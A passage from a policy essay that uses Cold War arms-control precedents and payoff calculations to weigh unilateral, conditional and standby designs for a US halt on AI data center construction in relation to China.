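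The United States lost little of military value by giving up biological weapons first. Nixon's advisers had concluded that the weapons were unreliable and that nuclear weapons were a better deterrent. The serious mistake was made during the treaty talks, when American and Soviet negotiators removed on-site inspections and a ban on research from the British draft. A halt on AI data centers would give up something far more valuable, so the United States would have even more reason to insist on inspections before making the halt permanent.

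### The nuclear test moratoriums

The Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear tests on March 31, 1958, after finishing a large series. The United States and Britain completed their own tests and stopped at the end of October. After two last Soviet tests in early November, all three countries observed an informal moratorium for almost three years. On September 1, 1961, the Soviet Union abruptly resumed testing. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks later, and in October the Soviet Union exploded the most powerful bomb ever built.

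The moratorium kept three nuclear powers from testing for nearly three years without a treaty, but the way it ended made Americans distrust another moratorium. In 1963 the three countries agreed to ban nuclear testing everywhere except underground, where tests were hardest to detect.

Mikhail Gorbachev tried again in August 1985. He stopped Soviet tests until January 1986 and offered to extend the halt if the United States stopped too. The United States kept testing, but he extended the halt several times anyway. By the time he ended it in February 1987, the United States had carried out more than 20 tests. Bidgood and Revill report that many of Reagan's officials remembered 1961 and were determined not to be fooled again. Reagan also thought the Soviet Union had finished the tests it needed, so a mutual halt would stop the United States from catching up.

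Chinese leaders could say the same about an American halt on data centers. The United States would be stopping while far ahead, so Beijing might see a request to match the halt as an attempt to keep that lead.

Gorbachev's halt still helped revive talks that led the United States and the Soviet Union to visit each other's test sites in 1988. Acting first succeeded most quickly in 1991. On September 27, President George H. W. Bush told Gorbachev by telephone that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, then announced it on television. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. But the Soviet Union was collapsing, and both countries wanted fewer of these weapons, whereas China and the United States do not want less AI.

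### NATO's missiles and the Kyoto resolution

On December 12, 1979, NATO decided to put 572 American missiles in Western Europe starting in 1983 and offered to negotiate limits with the Soviet Union, which was already deploying new missiles. Soviet negotiators walked out when the American missiles began to arrive in November 1983. Talks resumed in 1985, and on December 8, 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated both sides' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

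Sanders cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as a model for an AI deal, but the United States got that treaty by deploying missiles first. This is the best precedent for people who want to keep building data centers while the United States negotiates. However, the treaty took eight years, fear of nuclear war rose sharply during that time, and Gorbachev's wish to improve relations probably mattered as much as the missiles did. NATO could also reverse its buildup by destroying the missiles, whereas closing new data centers would not erase copies of a dangerous AI model if companies had already used them to develop one.

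The Senate tried to strengthen American negotiators in a different way before the Kyoto climate talks. On July 25, 1997, it voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any agreement that limited rich countries' emissions without also setting commitments for developing countries, including China, over the same period. The resolution also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy.

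Developing countries did not give way, and the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 set binding limits only for industrialized countries. The Clinton administration signed it in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and it took effect in 2005 without the United States. The Senate had made the American win-set so small that it no longer overlapped with the terms other countries would accept. A similar resolution on AI might work better in talks with China alone, because the two governments could accept the same limit at the same time. It would still fail if senators demanded terms that kept the United States permanently ahead.

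### Laws that depend on what China does

The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would keep its construction halt in place no matter how much China builds. Only its export clause depends on foreign laws. Congress could instead write a law whose terms depend on what China does.

| Design | If China refuses | If China joins | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional halt | American construction stays stopped | Both countries stop | China may gain by waiting |
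| Halt that starts when China joins | Construction continues | Both countries stop | Companies hurry to build beforehand |
| Halt that lapses after a year | The United States loses a year | Both countries stop | A year may be long enough to lose the lead in AI models |
| Standby law | Officials register chips, but construction continues | The president puts the limits into force | A president may never use it |

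A halt that starts only when China joins would protect the United States from restraining itself alone. In both payoff tables, China would then choose between mutual restraint, worth 4, and a mutual race, worth 2. Similarly, the Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled had ratified it. It also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out.

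A law on AI would need a different threshold. The United States gets nearly three-quarters of the world's new computing power and China gets about a tenth, so the United States could meet a two-thirds threshold alone, and even a 90 percent threshold could be met without China if every other country joined. Congress should simply name China in the law.

A halt that lapses would show more commitment, because American companies would stop first. Suppose the payoffs build up evenly over ten years and the United States stops for the first year. If China never joins, the average American payoff is 1.8, compared with 2 without a halt. If China joins at the end of that year, the average is 3.6. On these numbers, the halt would be worth trying if the chance of China joining was above one in nine, whereas a permanent halt requires an even chance.

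The deadline would also change China's choice. In the second table, China would average 2.3 if it let the halt lapse and 4.1 if it raced for a year and then joined, so it would probably wait until the last moment to join. These figures assume that inspectors could catch later cheating and that the United States could resume the race where it left off. The second assumption is doubtful, because the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. A halt of three to six months would be safer, but it would leave little time to negotiate.

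A country that acts first and sets a deadline for others to follow has to be prepared to enforce it. Gorbachev renewed his halt on nuclear tests even though the United States had not stopped testing, which showed that refusal had no immediate consequences. Congress made a better threat in a law that Bush signed in October 1992. It paused American nuclear tests, allowed a limited number later and banned them after September 1996 unless another country tested. The United States has not tested since Bush signed the law.

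A standby law would set up the chip register, inspectors and penalties now but delay the limits until China accepted equivalent ones. Beijing would have less reason to fear that Congress would block the deal, and the United States would not have given up any computing power. The law would be weaker proof of good faith than a halt. The president would also have to certify that China had joined, which Trump might refuse to do even if it had.

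Chinese experts have at least noticed proposals of this kind. A research center at Fudan University described Anthropic's idea as a conditional pause in which leading laboratories in several countries would stop together under verification. The center inferred that both the United States and China would have to take part.

The standby law seems the best first step because most of its requirements would be useful even if talks failed. Congress could add a short halt later if China showed interest but doubted American intentions. The United States could then follow Bidgood and Revill's advice by telling China privately before announcing the halt and stating exactly what it covers. Gorbachev's public announcement in 1985, one day after his private letter, helped convince American officials that he wanted publicity more than an agreement.

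### What Beijing would learn from a halt over electricity bills

Many Americans who want to stop data centers are angry about electricity prices. A halt passed for that reason would still slow American AI, but Beijing would learn very little from it about whether the United States would accept limits on AI itself. The Brussels Times treats high bills and local opposition as American weaknesses that may give China an advantage, because China can connect data centers to the grid without a political fight.

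Unilateral restraint can still send a signal to other countries when its motives are mixed. Nixon gave up biological weapons partly because of domestic pressure and partly because they had little military value, and a treaty still followed. But he renounced the weapons themselves, and the renunciation did not depend on the domestic pressure continuing. A halt to data center construction over electricity bills would leave the United States free to train any model in existing data centers, and to resume building once the bills came down.

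Chinese officials could judge an American halt by what would end it. Hawley's proposed moratorium would end with a guarantee on electricity rates, so a company could satisfy it by paying for a power plant. China would have no good reason to restrain its own developers in return for that. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill is more ambiguous, because it would require safe AI along with lower electricity bills, union jobs and local consent. If Congress wanted China to respond, it would do better to address electricity in one law and limits on AI in another, with Chinese participation as an explicit condition of the limits.
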